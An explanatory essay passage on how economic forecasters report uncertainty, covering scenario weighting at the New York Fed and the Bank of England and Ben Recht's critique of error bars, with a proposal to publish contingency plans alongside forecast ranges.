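Real forecasts show the same dependence. In December 2007, when a US recession began, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the chance of shrinking output at roughly 15%, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little risk of it. Adrian and colleagues found that different references from then implied sharply different weights for the same scenarios, and that the scenarios covered only part of the relevant risks. For December 2018, a calmer period, the scenarios came much closer to covering them.

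A team at the Bank of England has applied the method to the three April 2026 scenarios. Three years ahead, the mixture captured about 87% of the inflation risk in a survey of British firms. For interest rates one year ahead, it spanned only about the middle half of the distribution implied by market prices. The weights could still be wrong, since the firms and the markets may both be wrong. But the exercise lets critics see and check the Bank's judgement, which answers part of Aikman's objection.

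### What error bars leave out

The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks the debate relies too much on probabilities. In the post *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), Recht complains that officials who want to report uncertainty nearly always end up with error bars (prediction intervals), and jokes that a good engineer would just double them. Forecasters usually build these intervals by assuming a bell curve, and the resulting probability depends on modelling decisions that nobody can verify.

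Recht also suspects that ranges let forecasters avoid being wrong, and doubts that a range for economic growth changes many policy decisions. Recht's post is partly a reply to Manski, who argues for publishing ranges and lists many sources of uncertainty. Recht counts only a couple that forecasters can put numbers on.

Some of this is right. A range built from past errors can't allow for a new kind of shock, and the Bank's decision to exclude the pandemic shows how much the range depends on the forecaster's judgement. Doubling the width is not absurd either, and even that would have been too little for the executives who forecast stock returns.

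A single range forecast can't be wrong, but a long record can show that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Ranges matter more for some decisions than for others. Recht's growth example is a weak case for ranges because no particular action follows from the number, whereas a calendar order or a flood trigger changes directly with the forecast.

Recht would prefer an account of what to do if the forecast turns out to be wrong. An agency can print that next to the range. Under "368 to 552 patients, 90%", the ministry could add that the forecast assumes no new flu strain, and that the ministry will postpone planned operations and open the reserve ward if admissions are heading past 552.
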